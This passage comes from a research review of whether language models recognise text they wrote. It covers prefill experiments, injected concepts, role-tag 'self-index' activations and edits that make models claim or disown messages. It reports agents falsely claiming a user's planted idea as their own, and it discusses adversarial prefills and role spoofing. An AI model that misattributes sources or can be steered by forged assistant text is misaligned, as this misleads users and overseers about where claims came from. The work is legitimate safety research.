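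All six models in the main study date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind the best current ones. They had to answer in a fixed format with no room to reason. The 200 conversations in each condition are less varied than 200 people would be, because the software always chose the model's most probable next token. These conversations give precise figures for the six models on this task, but little evidence of how another model would do.

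### Who said what in a group

Several tests from 2026 use longer and more natural conversations, but their questions are about human speakers. *GroupMemBench* (2026) contains about 120,000 messages, with dialogues averaging 2.7 million tokens, and the answers to some of its questions depend on who asks. *Beyond Dyadic Memory* (2026) introduces VoxPolyBench, which uses spoken conversations over several sessions and tests whether a model can identify who made a remark and to whom. Many earlier tests gave the model the speakers' names, which removes much of the difficulty.

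*SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) describes attributing messages to the right person as one of two main bottlenecks for memory in group conversations. Its proposed system stores the original messages with their speakers' names, alongside its own summaries of each person and the group. The system answered 70.85% of the questions in LoCoMo, an older test based on conversations between two people, but that score covers memory in general, not only attribution.

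These tests measure whether a model can distinguish one outside source from another. Raye and Johnson's students were better at remembering who had said what when they had taken part themselves, so in people this skill needn't go together with distinguishing one's own words from someone else's. There is no reason to assume that the two go together in models. For example, a model could reliably distinguish Alice from Bob and still mistake its own summary of their conversation for something Alice said.

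### Agents that adopt a user's idea

*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how more capable models, working as agents that carry out tasks with tools, respond when a user confidently suggests the wrong solution. Part of the analysis examines the reverse error, in which a model claims the user's idea as its own.

The tasks for this analysis came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software projects. For each one, a language model that had seen the correct fix wrote a plausible but wrong suggestion beginning "I think". The researchers replaced any advice already in the report with this suggestion and gave the report to the agent.

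Wu and colleagues then used a language model as a judge. It first extracted every passage of the agent's reasoning where the agent claimed an idea as its own or credited it to the user. It then identified which of those passages referred to the planted suggestion. They repeated the procedure on the same tasks without the suggestion, because an agent can come up with a plausible wrong idea by itself and the judge can make mistakes.

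For both Gemini models in this analysis, agents claimed the idea in the first person more than twice as often when the suggestion was present. In one case, the user had suggested changing a function called `stack`, and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote, "My gut feeling is that the issue lies within the stack method itself." In another, the user had blamed how a login form cleaned its input, and the same model later wrote that it had initially thought this was a data-cleaning problem.

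The comparison with the control makes it likely that the user's message caused many of these claims. Whether a claim is evidence of source confusion depends on its wording. "Initially, I thought" gives a false history of the idea. "My plan is to rewrite this function" may only mean that the agent has accepted the advice, as an employee might say "my plan" about a manager's proposal. The judge's instructions counted both kinds of statement as first-person claims, so the doubling overstates how often agents misidentified where an idea came from. Wu and colleagues write at one point that agents "might" attribute the suggestions to themselves, but they conclude that agents frequently do, which a count of first-person claims cannot establish.

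The wrong suggestions also lowered the agents' success rates. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 77.2% to 68.8%, Claude Opus 4.8's from 90.0% to 75.5%, and GPT-5.5's from 80.5% to 64.0%. But an agent can follow bad advice while knowing who gave it. In one trace, the agent wrote, "I MUST obey the user." Wu and colleagues don't report whether agents that claimed the suggestion as their own failed more often than agents that credited the user, so the lower scores can't be attributed to source confusion.

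## Whether models recognise text they wrote

In the word-pair tests, a model could find the right answer by looking back at the user's message. Prefill, in which a developer writes part of the assistant's turn, makes a harder test possible, because the developer's words have the same role tag as the model's real output. An experimenter can therefore keep the tag fixed, vary who wrote the text, and ask the model whether the words are its own. (Other experiments keep the text fixed and change its label.)

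Apart from rounding differences, an ordinary language model computes the same internal states from the same tokens, whether it generated them or a developer typed them. So it can recognise its own text only by whether the words resemble its writing or what it would have written at that point.

### Style and quality

Early studies of self-recognition gave models a sample of text, usually in a user message, and reached conflicting conclusions. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could reliably tell its own text from text by people, according to *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026). The same year, Davidson and colleagues found that models mostly claimed as their own whichever answer they judged best.

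Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, had ten models read 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500. Each model had written a tenth of them. When asked which of the ten had written a text, the models were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of answers named a GPT or Claude model, although these had written only 40% of the texts. In their reasoning, the ten models often associated good writing with these two families.

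Bai and colleagues also asked each model whether it had written the text. A model that always said no would score 90%, but the models averaged 82.1% for short texts and 72.3% for long ones. GPT-5 almost never said it had written a text, while GLM-4.5 said so for nearly half of them. These models had strong biases in how they answered, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they recognised their own writing.

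St. Amand and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to how the tests were designed. They tested 13 to 21 models, depending on the condition. Models were better at recognising their own text when they chose between two texts than when they judged one, and when the texts appeared in a user message rather than in the assistant's own turns.

Much of the models' apparent skill at recognising their own text came from judging quality. They recognised it well against text from weaker models, as ranked by people's votes, but did worse than chance against text from stronger ones. When models chose between two texts, the rate at which they identified their own text rose with the rate at which they preferred it. Depending on the kind of text, one rate accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in the other.

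Text quality did not fully explain how well models recognised their own writing. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how each model would do against an equally ranked one, and 21 of 23 model configurations scored above chance when pairs of texts were shown in a user message. When a single text was shown in the assistant's turn, only 8 of 12 did, and all 12 were within five percentage points of chance. The single-text arrangement is the closest to an ordinary conversation, where a model's earlier replies are already tagged as its own and no rival text appears beside them.

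### An intention planted afterwards

Besides style, a model might recognise that it didn't write a word because the word doesn't match what it was about to write. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models use this mismatch.

A model processes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Later tokens can draw on the activations of earlier ones. By the end of a question, the activations contain information about the likely reply. Researchers can also change activations directly. One method, concept injection, adds a pattern that represents a word. To get the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations after "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words.

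In the experiment, Lindsey gave Claude a sentence and asked what word it brought to mind, then prefilled an unrelated word, such as "bread", as Claude's answer. Lindsey next asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude usually called the word an accident. Lindsey then repeated the conversation but added the matching pattern to the activations on the sentence, before the prefilled reply. Claude called the word an accident less often, and in the examples Lindsey gives, it made up a reason for having chosen it.

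Lindsey ran the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words on a range of Claude models. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but many other models showed it to some degree. Several controls narrow down the explanation:

- Lindsey also injected the pattern for a different, random word. When comparing models, Lindsey measured the effect against this control or against no injection, whichever produced fewer claims of accident.
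- Injecting the matching pattern after the prefilled word, on the question about intent, did not have a similar effect.
- Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, so the injection had not simply overwritten it.

The scoring was slightly biased toward acceptance. If Claude claimed the word and then backed away from the claim, Lindsey did not count the reply as calling the word an accident.

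The second control shows that Claude's judgement depends partly on activations from before the reply. Lindsey suggests that the model checks whether the reply matches its earlier prediction. People similarly use traces of mental effort to recognise their own ideas. Lindsey's experiment in effect gave the model a false trace.

But a person's trace comes from producing the word, whereas the model's prediction exists before any reply and would be the same if a developer supplied the reply. The prediction contains information only about what the model was likely to say.

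The injection may also have changed how the model represented the sentence. If that representation now involves bread, "bread" is a sensible answer when the model is asked what the sentence brings to mind. The copying control shows that the injection preserved the words, but it could still have changed their meaning. Claude would then have accepted the word because it fitted the altered sentence, which doesn't require a separate record of an intention.

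### Replications and objections

Most later work has examined a companion experiment, in which Lindsey injected a pattern into the model and asked it whether it noticed an "injected thought". At the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. There were no false alarms in 100 trials without injection.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) replicated the detection of injected concepts in an open 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) did the same with 821 concepts in Qwen and Llama models, which often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failed attempt on a larger Llama model, but it covered only two concepts.

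One objection is that models only seem to detect an injected concept because the injection disturbs their answers. *Introspection or entropy?*, a study of 14 open models, found that injecting a concept also pushed answers to "Is the Earth flat?" toward yes. The injection seemed to weaken whichever answer the model had favoured. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) disputes that a general push toward yes explains detection, and traces a pathway that is absent before chat training.

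A general disturbance is a poor explanation for the prefill result, because the effect remained when Lindsey compared it with the effect of a random word's pattern. Even *Introspection or entropy?* accepts that some models use their earlier internal states to judge a prefilled reply.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a different objection. They added trials in which only the prompt steered the model toward a concept, and nothing was injected into its activations. Four open models frequently reported injections in these trials too, which suggests they were detecting something unusual rather than the injection itself. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an unusual internal change still counts as introspection if the model's report depends on that change through an internal process and doesn't simply put the change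 into words.

This dispute matters less for authorship than it seems, because a check for oddness can't establish who wrote a word, even if the check counts as introspection. "Bread" is odd after an unrelated sentence, and the injected pattern makes it less odd without changing who wrote it.

Answers also depend on how the question is asked. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, asked ten open models Lindsey's question, and the models said they had intended an average of 25.3% of prefilled replies. Asking whether anyone had tampered with the reply produced different results.

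### More confidence after their own words

A model may also respond differently to its own text when nobody asks about authorship. Researchers call text that a model really generated on-policy text, because "policy" is their term for the way a system chooses its outputs. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, compared how uncertain models were about the next token after on-policy text and after text from elsewhere. They measured the uncertainty as entropy:

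H = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ

Here pᵥ is the probability of token v, and the sum covers every possible next token. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one token is certain, 0.69 when two are equally likely, and 2.30 when ten are.

For Llama 3.1 70B, a chat model from Meta, the median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web pages, which is equivalent to a choice among nearly six equally likely tokens. But chat replies differ from web pages in many ways besides authorship, so G. and Lindsey also had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts and read one another's answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. If one model's answers had been easier to predict for every model, all five should have had their lowest entropy on those.

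G. and Lindsey report that entropy is three to four times lower overall on a model's own text, but the gap depends on model size. In the comparison across models, the gap was close to zero or slightly reversed at about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

The gap also depends on training. G. and Lindsey tested OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, after each stage of its training. The base model, trained only to predict text, showed essentially no gap. After the model learned to imitate example answers, a gap appeared, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers extended the gap to text in the user's turn and text without tags. Training with rewards for answers that a program could check then widened it. Neither imitation nor preference training requires the model to train on text it has just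 generated, so the gap can appear without that kind of training.

Part of the explanation is surprise, which is high when a token had a low probability. If a token had probability p, its surprise is S = −log p. When a model generates text by drawing from its own probabilities, the average surprise of the next token is exactly its entropy, H. Another author's words will often be more surprising than that. G. and Lindsey added single tokens to fixed contexts and measured how the entropy changed:

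ΔH / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

In the first term, a token more surprising than expected raises the entropy of the next prediction, and a less surprising one lowers it. The sensitivity, a, was similar in the base model and the chat model. The constant β was near zero for web text but strongly negative in the chat format, where entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Changing the activations that track surprise also changed the entropy, so the link is causal. These small changes can build up over a reply, with each unsurprising token making the next prediction more confident.

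G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition, but predictable text could have the same effect without the model judging who wrote it. One of their experiments suggests this. They asked Llama to think of a food and prefilled "Haggis is", an opening the same model had written when asked to describe haggis. The opening fitted only the question about haggis, and the rest of the answer had higher entropy when the opening followed the request to think of a food. The same was true of all eight topics they tried. The base model showed the opposite pattern, so the mention of haggis in one of the questions can't be the whole explanation.

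Entropy also doesn't measure belief. After a model writes "They opened in 1931", the entropy of its next-word predictions may fall even if the model is no more confident about the date.

### Two mechanisms

G. and Lindsey also asked Llama to report whether the start of its answer had been prefilled. To find out what the report depended on, they replaced the stored internal states for the user's question with those from a related question and left the answer unchanged. For a prefilled answer about haggis, for example, they replaced the states for "Think of a food" with those for the request to describe haggis.

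In the five topics where Llama reliably detected short prefills, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 before the replacement. Afterwards, the probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. In all eight topics, the reverse procedure could make Llama report a prefill that had never happened.

The replacement worked even when G. and Lindsey made it after the answer was complete, just before Llama gave its verdict. Changing only the directions that track surprise and entropy did not alter the verdict, and making the rest of the change reproduced the full effect. Llama's verdict must therefore come from a different mechanism than its increased confidence. Llama seems to compare the answer with the stored question when someone asks.

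G. and Lindsey describe the stored states as the model's intent. But replacing those states also gives the model, in effect, a different question, and an answer about haggis fits a question about haggis. As with Lindsey's sentence about bread, the result shows that the fit between question and answer matters, but not that the model remembers a plan. The tests also used simple prompts and models well behind the current best, so they don't show what happens in long sessions, where a model's text alternates with documents and tool results.

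### What gives inserted text away

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested newer models on everyday preferences, such as tea or coffee. They chose trivial topics because a model might reject a harmful statement for its content, whoever wrote it. They asked each of 1,527 questions in seven wordings and kept those that a model always answered the same way, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text favouring the other option, either as reasoning, as the opening of an answer or as a complete earlier reply. Finally, they asked the model whether all the assistant's text was its own, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" immediately.

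Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of the inserted texts, depending on where they appeared, and none of the genuine ones. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of inserted texts flagged and the share of genuine texts accepted, was therefore between about 55% and about 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

When Opus 4.5 had to answer immediately, it was strongly inclined to say "me", so it raised no false alarms but had a low detection rate. Most of the models in the word-pair test had the opposite bias. Four of the eight models that Wang and colleagues tested flagged almost nothing. Opus 4.5 did much better when it could reason before answering, reaching 96% balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning, so its immediate answers understate its ability.

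In the basic version of the test, the tested model had written the inserted text itself, in response to a separate request to argue for that option, so "not me" was correct only in the sense that the model hadn't written the text in this conversation. Wang and colleagues also had other models reword the text without changing its argument. The rewording raised the odds that the tested model would flag the text about fivefold for Opus 4.5 and 23-fold for Claude Haiku 4.5, but made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash.

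When the inserted text contradicted a model's usual preference, the odds of detection were about 1.7 times higher in the Claude models. The effect on whether a model returned to its usual answer was much larger, with odds 6.5 to 32 times higher across the eight models. In one case, an inserted reply recommended upbeat pop as background music. Asked for a final answer, Opus chose lo-fi beats and didn't mention the earlier reply. This change doesn't establish that Opus recognised the reply as inserted, because it may have just answered the question again.

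Wang and colleagues also sorted the reasons Opus 4.5 gave in 2,322 cases where it flagged inserted text. The model could give several reasons in the same case.

| Reason given | Inserted reasoning | Inserted opening | Inserted earlier reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual structure or format | 97.0% | 21.4% | 2.8% |
| Unfamiliar style | 25.3% | 76.6% | 68.5% |
| Experiences or tastes it doesn't have | 7.7% | 57.2% | 43.5% |
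| Contradiction within the text | 15.9% | 11.5% | 50.2% |

A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict, but the rewording experiment supports the idea that style matters. The 97% figure for inserted reasoning comes mostly from a visible tag marking the text as thinking, which Opus rarely writes in answer to a casual question, so the result reflects the format at least as much as the words.

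In longer, harmless transcripts, the format and the success of the work also affected which text models claimed as their own. Opus 4.5 distinguished its own work from other models' well on software tasks but was near chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the reverse. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim software work that had succeeded, much as models in the earlier studies claimed the better text. Opus 4.6 answered "not me" to nearly all the software transcripts, including most of its own successful ones. In one set of transcripts, the software had added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a clue, and removing them substantially changed the results.

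To rule out such differences between tasks, Wang and colleagues took fixed conversations and replaced single assistant replies with text from elsewhere. Opus 4.6 did best of 14 models, scoring 0.80, which means it would rate a replaced reply as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. But when the models were only asked to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned the replacement, so this ability gives little protection in ordinary use.

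### Memory or familiarity

When a language model generates text, software draws each token from the model's probabilities, and the token itself is the only record of the draw. Suppose a model gives "Rowan" a probability of 90% and "Rowe" 10%. If the software draws "Rowe", the model has written an unlikely word that it may later attribute to someone else. If a developer types "Rowan" instead, the model's internal states are the same as if it had generated the name, so asking the model who wrote it cannot distinguish the two cases.

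Recognition in these experiments is therefore a guess based on familiarity and fit, not a memory of authorship. The guess can still be well informed, because a model can draw on its own earlier predictions, which another reader of the same text doesn't have. The experiments by Lindsey and by G. and Lindsey suggest that some models do this. G. and Lindsey also found that the direction in Llama's activations that tracked entropy for its own replies was almost unrelated to the one for replies swapped in from another model. This could reflect something beyond surprise, but the other replies came from a much smaller model, so quality or style might explain the difference. People rely on familiarity too. Singh and colleagues cite work by Asher Koriat showing that apparent insight into one's own memory can come from such shallow cues.

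Even a saved chain of thought, which may show how the model arrived at a claim, is text that a developer can prefill.

Suppose a developer changes 1931 to 1934 in the assistant's first answer in the conversation about the Calder Street baths. The new year fits the question and the style of the reply, so the model has almost no evidence of the edit and would probably identify 1934 as its own. If the developer had written 1066 instead, the model would be much more likely to deny writing it, but it would probably be just as likely to deny it if it had generated 1066 itself through unlucky sampling.

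## How models represent the author of a message internally

In the prefill experiments, researchers kept the role tag fixed and varied who had written the text. In the reverse experiment, they give a model the same text under different role tags and compare the resulting activations.

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can track who wrote a message. It can use content, because short instructions usually come from users and structured data from tools. It can also use structure, meaning the tokens that mark where each message begins and whose it is. If only these tokens differ and the words stay the same, any difference in the activations must come from the structure.

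### One message under three tags

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, ran this experiment on 25 open-weight models from 14 developers. They took 150 short descriptions, such as an account of three entries on a ledger page, and placed each one in an assistant message, a user message and a system message. The descriptions contain no "I" or "you", no instructions and no names of roles, so their wording doesn't indicate who wrote them. The models didn't generate these texts, so a model's "own" message in this study means one with the assistant's tag.

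In the main arrangement, the description opens the conversation and a user message follows. In the other, which the researchers call natural order, a user first asks for a short description, as in an ordinary chat.

The researchers write the activations for a token as a sum:

h⁽ʳ⁾ ≈ c + 1[r = A] · u + ε⁽ʳ⁾

Here h⁽ʳ⁾ stands for the activations at one layer when the message has role r, and c is the part that depends on the content and stays the same across roles. The self-index, u, is a difference in internal states that marks a message as the model's own. The term 1[r = A] equals 1 if the role is assistant and 0 if it is user or system, so the model adds u only to its own messages. The term ε contains everything else that varies with the role.

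The equation is a hypothesis, and it would be false if a model represented the three roles as equally different from one another. The model could then tell the roles apart, but it would have no self-index, because its own messages would differ from the user's no more than the user's differ from the system's.

A model can also have a self-index without using it. Later layers compute weighted sums of activations, and the weights determine whether u affects the result. A model doesn't need u to report the last number in a message, but it needs u or some other trace of the tag to say who wrote the message.

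### Three ways to measure the mark

The main measure is geometric. Let D_US be the distance between the activations for the user and system versions of a text, and define D_AU and D_AS in the same way for the assistant version. Then

R_A = D_US / [(D_AU + D_AS) / 2]

Suppose the user and system versions are 2 units apart and the assistant version is 10 units from each. Then R_A is 0.2. The ratio for the user version, R_U, is 10 divided by the average of 10 and 2, or about 1.67, and R_S is the same. If all three versions were equally far apart, every ratio would be 1.

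Li and colleagues count a layer as carrying the index if R_A is the smallest of the three ratios in at least 80% of 75 test texts. A model has a self-index if at least one layer after the first third carries the index, either on the message or where the model begins its reply. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the words "assistant", "user" and "system" start out almost equally far apart, with an R_A of 0.98. After the first layer, R_A on the message is 0.26, and the assistant version is the most distinct of the three at all 64 layers in all 75 texts.

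Another measure compares the model's predictions for the next token at each point in the message. For two sets of predictions, P and Q, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ pᵥ log(pᵥ / qᵥ)

where pᵥ and qᵥ are the probabilities of token v. It is zero when the predictions are identical. The researchers divided the divergence between the assistant version and the others by the divergence between the user and system versions. A ratio above 1 means that the assistant's tag changes the predictions more than a switch between user and system does.

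The remaining measure tracks how much of the difference survives from the first third of the message to the last. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the assistant version and the others kept 99% of its size, while the difference between the user and system versions kept 50%. For comparison, changing one ordinary word in a sentence before the message, such as "hospital" to "school", produced a difference that kept 39%. The messages were only about 50 to 65 tokens long, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the difference would last through a long document.

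These measures all describe the same difference in activations, so they don't independently confirm one another. The researchers predicted that the ratio of divergences would be about 1/R_A² at the last layer, and the 25 models fell in nearly the same order on both quantities, with a correlation of 0.94. But a model computes its predictions directly from its last layer, so a larger difference there will usually change them more. The correlation therefore mainly shows that the mark affects the models' output.

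### Which models recognise their own messages

To test recognition, Li and colleagues asked models, "Who wrote the message before this question?" and offered three answers: the AI assistant, the user or the system. They counted a model as recognising its own messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for user or system messages.

Thirteen of the 25 models had a self-index, and seven of those also recognised their own messages. The other twelve had neither. If the two traits were unrelated, all seven models that recognised their own messages would fall among the 13 only about 0.4% of the time. This figure assumes the models are independent, although several share a developer.

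The next-token predictions show the same order. In the seven models that recognised their own messages, the assistant's tag changed the predictions by a median of 5.1 times as much as a switch between user and system did. The median ratio was 1.3 in the six models with only an index and 0.46 in the twelve with neither.

Some link between the index and recognition was inevitable, because the inputs differed only in how the template marked the role, and a model that answers differently must have different activations somewhere. However, the model could have attended to the role tag only once it was asked the question. The more informative finding is that the models that recognised their own messages already represented them differently before the question.

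Models that meet the 10-point margin differ widely in skill. After reasoning, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b labelled 97% of its own messages as its own, and none of the others, while LG's EXAONE-4.0.1-32B labelled 17% of its own messages that way and up to 5% of the others. EXAONE therefore "recognises" its own messages by this measure, even though it failed to identify most of them.

The cutoffs also affect the claim that no model recognises its own messages without an index. Moonlight-16B-A3B, from Moonshot AI, has no index by the researchers' definition. It gave "you" an average probability of 66% for assistant messages and 59% for the others, and the assistant version got the higher probability in 136 of the 150 texts. The gap is consistent but too small to count as recognition. The researchers report that their result holds for any margin of at least 8 points. If they required R_A to be smallest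 in 70% of texts instead of 80%, Moonlight would have an index. The evidence therefore better supports a strong association between having an index and recognising one's own messages than a strict rule.

Results also changed with the order of the conversation. In natural order, five of 17 models recognised their own messages, including Google's Gemma-4-31B, which in the main arrangement had no index and did not recognise its own messages. Again, no model without an index recognised its own messages.

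### Removing and installing the mark

An association between a model's activations and a text's author doesn't show that the model uses those activations to answer, so researchers also edit activations directly. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) compared activations for the model's texts with those for texts by people, and found a direction (a fixed combination of activations) that could be used to make the model claim or deny authorship. Removing this direction from the activations for the text cut the model's claims of authorship by 50% to 60%. Because the compared texts had different real authors, the direction could reflect the model's writing style rather than authorship itself.

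Li and colleagues looked for directions that depend on the tag. At each layer, they found the eight along which the assistant and user versions of the same texts differed most. They then replaced a token's position along those eight directions with its position in the other version:

x ← x + (yB − xB)Bᵀ

In this formula, x is the token's activations, y is the activations of the same token in the other version, and the columns of B are the eight directions. The edit changes activations only along those directions. A removal gives an assistant message the user version's values, and an installation gives a user message the assistant version's values.

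The tests covered six models, one both with and without reasoning. The table shows how often each model output "you". The post-edit figures are calculated from the published effects.

| Model | Assistant message | After removal | User message | After installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 80% | 4% | 4% | 53% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 97% | 1% | 0% | 69% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% | 1% | 0% | 46% |
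| gpt-oss-120b | 99% | 3% | 0% | 51% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 41% | 0% | 9% | 49% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 24% | 7% | 5% | 25% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Removal worked in every case, and the models almost never identified messages that still had the assistant's tag as their own. Installation made most of them identify a good share of the user's messages as their own, but it barely affected Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3-Flash. Installation had a larger effect in every model with 64 directions per layer instead of eight, though GLM still identified only about 8% of user messages as its own.

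Editing eight random directions changed the answers by at most 15 percentage points, while the real removals changed them by at least 17. The difference is clear for the Qwen and gpt-oss models but small for the weakest. The edits also left other abilities intact. Every model still reported the last number in the message and multiplied two numbers correctly at least 93% of the time.

The edits changed activations on the message and the tokens after it, and left the role tag unchanged. A model that relied on the tag could still have answered correctly, but these models' answers followed the edited activations. A correct role tag in the context therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer about who wrote the message.

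In the Qwen and gpt-oss models, the edits had the most effect on the tokens that close the message and in layers before the last third. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) found that adding a pattern to a model's activations could make it label almost every summary it read as its own, or almost none. Here too, the effect came mainly from positions outside the summary.

### A game that never asks about authorship

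The edits could have affected only how the models answer one question. To check this, Li and colleagues devised a number-guessing game in which the right move depends on who wrote a message, but the model is never asked who wrote it. One player, the setter, picks a secret number and the other guesses it. One message reads, for example, "I'll be the setter." The user then says it is the model's turn. If the message has the assistant's tag, the model is the setter and should reply "Go ahead". If it has the user's tag, the model should guess a number.

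Before running the full experiment, the researchers played eight games with each model under each of two sets of instructions, and continued only where the unedited model followed the tag and could answer a simple control question. This excluded MiMo and EXAONE, which nearly always acted as the setter, whoever had made the announcement. Both had also been weak at recognising their own messages. The other models acted as the setter in every trial game when the announcement was their own and in none when it was the user's.

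The next table shows, in percentage points, how much the edits changed the share of games in which the model acted as the setter. The removal edit applies to the model's own announcement, and the installation edit applies to the user's.

| Model | Instructions | Removal | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | Basic | 0 | +5 |
| | One sentence added | 0 | +25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | Basic | −41 | 0 |
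| | One sentence added | −4 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Basic | −53 | +56 |
| | One sentence added | −36 | +72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | One sentence added | −100 | +20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Basic | −8 | +52 |
| | One sentence added | 0 | +66 |

Thirteen of the 18 edits moved the model toward the predicted role, and the other five had no effect. Random edits changed the share by at most 2 points. The models therefore use the same mark to answer questions about authorship and, in effect, to help work out whom "I" refers to.

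The game also shows that the models don't rely only on the mark. Removing it made Qwen3.8-27B disown nearly all its messages, but without reasoning the model still played the setter in every game. With reasoning, the effect of removal fell from 41 points to 4 when the researchers added one sentence telling the model to answer directly if the user asked something that was not a move in the game. Only gpt-oss-20b changed substantially in both directions under both sets of instructions.

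An error of this kind could affect what a model does even if the model never misstates who wrote what. Suppose the model in the conversation about the Calder Street baths writes, "I'll check the opening date before we finish the plaque." If it later treats that message as the user's, it may wait for the user to check the date.

### Tags and the formatting around them

A chat template often does more than change the word "user" to "assistant". The template for Qwen3.8-27B inserts an empty reasoning block, a pair of markers with nothing between them, before an earlier assistant message but not before user or system messages. The model could therefore be responding to the block rather than the role.

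Li and colleagues tested this with a template setting that leaves the block out. With reasoning turned off, the number of layers where the assistant message was distinct fell from 64 to 9, all in the first fifth of the model, which no longer met their definition of an index. The probability of answering "you" for an assistant message fell from 79% to 10%. With reasoning turned on, the index remained at 51 layers on the message, and the model still claimed 63% of its own messages.

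The researchers give several reasons for thinking that formatting doesn't explain their results:

- Installing the mark in a user message, which lacks the extra formatting, can make a model claim the message.
- Microsoft's phi-4 and IBM's Granite-4.1-30B have an index although their templates add no formatting to assistant messages.
- When the researchers hid the two extra tokens in the gpt-oss template from the rest of the model, gpt-oss-20b still claimed 61% of its own messages, down from 77%, and gpt-oss-120b claimed 94%, down from 97%.

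The gpt-oss result is the most convincing. The installed values came from messages that had the formatting, so installing them can't rule out the formatting as their source. Neither phi-4 nor Granite recognised its own messages, and in the main arrangement all seven models that recognised theirs have templates that add formatting. Gemma is a better counterexample, because it recognised its own messages in natural order and its template adds no formatting. Recognition therefore doesn't require formatting, but formatting contributes to it and accounts for most of it in one mode of Qwen3.8-27B.

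This complicates a comparison between generations of Qwen. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B have the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but no self-index. Li and colleagues conclude that architecture alone doesn't create the index, and conjecture that it forms when training rewards a model for distinguishing its own records from outside information, as in tool use. But the older models' templates don't add the empty block, so the fairest comparison uses reasoning and omits the block from all three. In that comparison, Qwen3.8-27B claimed 63% of its own messages, Qwen3.6-27B claimed none, and Qwen3.5-27B claimed 2%. Training probably matters, though comparing the same model before and after the relevant training would be a much better test.

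Formatting may also matter to developers, because systems differ in whether they keep a model's earlier reasoning. Removing reasoning blocks to save space could make a model worse at identifying its own messages, even if the blocks were empty.

### A response to a label

Li and colleagues compare the self-index to corollary discharge, a signal that an animal's nervous system uses to mark sensations the animal itself has caused. A singing cricket, for instance, dampens its response to its own chirps. They compare recognition to the mirror test, in which an animal must recognise its reflection. They use "self" to mean a capacity to separate one's own material from everything else, and do not address the question of experience.

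The comparison with the cricket is partly misleading, because the cricket's signal comes from singing, whereas the self-index comes from how the template presents a message. Text that a researcher placed under the assistant's tag gets the self-index even though the model never produced it. When Qwen3.8-27B answers "you" in this study, its answer matches the label but is wrong about who wrote the text.

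The researchers defend this choice by arguing that a deployed model's only record of what it wrote is its context. That is reasonable as long as the harness labels everything correctly. If it does, the study shows whether a model can tell which messages are its own. The study gives no evidence about whether the model remembers writing anything or gives its own statements undue weight.

A model may mark who wrote a message without keeping that mark attached to each fact in it. *Slot Machines* (2026), a study of how models keep track of several people or things, found that part of the activations represented items the current speaker had mentioned earlier, whether that speaker was the user or the assistant. It found no part that represented only the user's items, or only the assistant's, across both speakers' turns. Information from the user also seemed to persist further into later turns.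 A model could therefore clearly mark its message about the baths as its own and still lose the link between that message and the year 1931 by the time it writes the plaque.

### When style and tag disagree

In ordinary conversations, a message's role tag and its style are both evidence of who wrote it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that when the two suggest different roles, models' internal representations follow the style more than the tag.

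This is consistent with the self-index, even though both studies include gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Li and colleagues used the same neutral text under every tag, so style could not mask the tag's effect. Ye and colleagues also trained their measuring tool on identical texts under different tags, and it could tell the tags apart. Both studies therefore show that the tag leaves a trace in the activations. The trace can be strong enough to decide the answer when nothing competes with it, and still be weaker than style when the two conflict.

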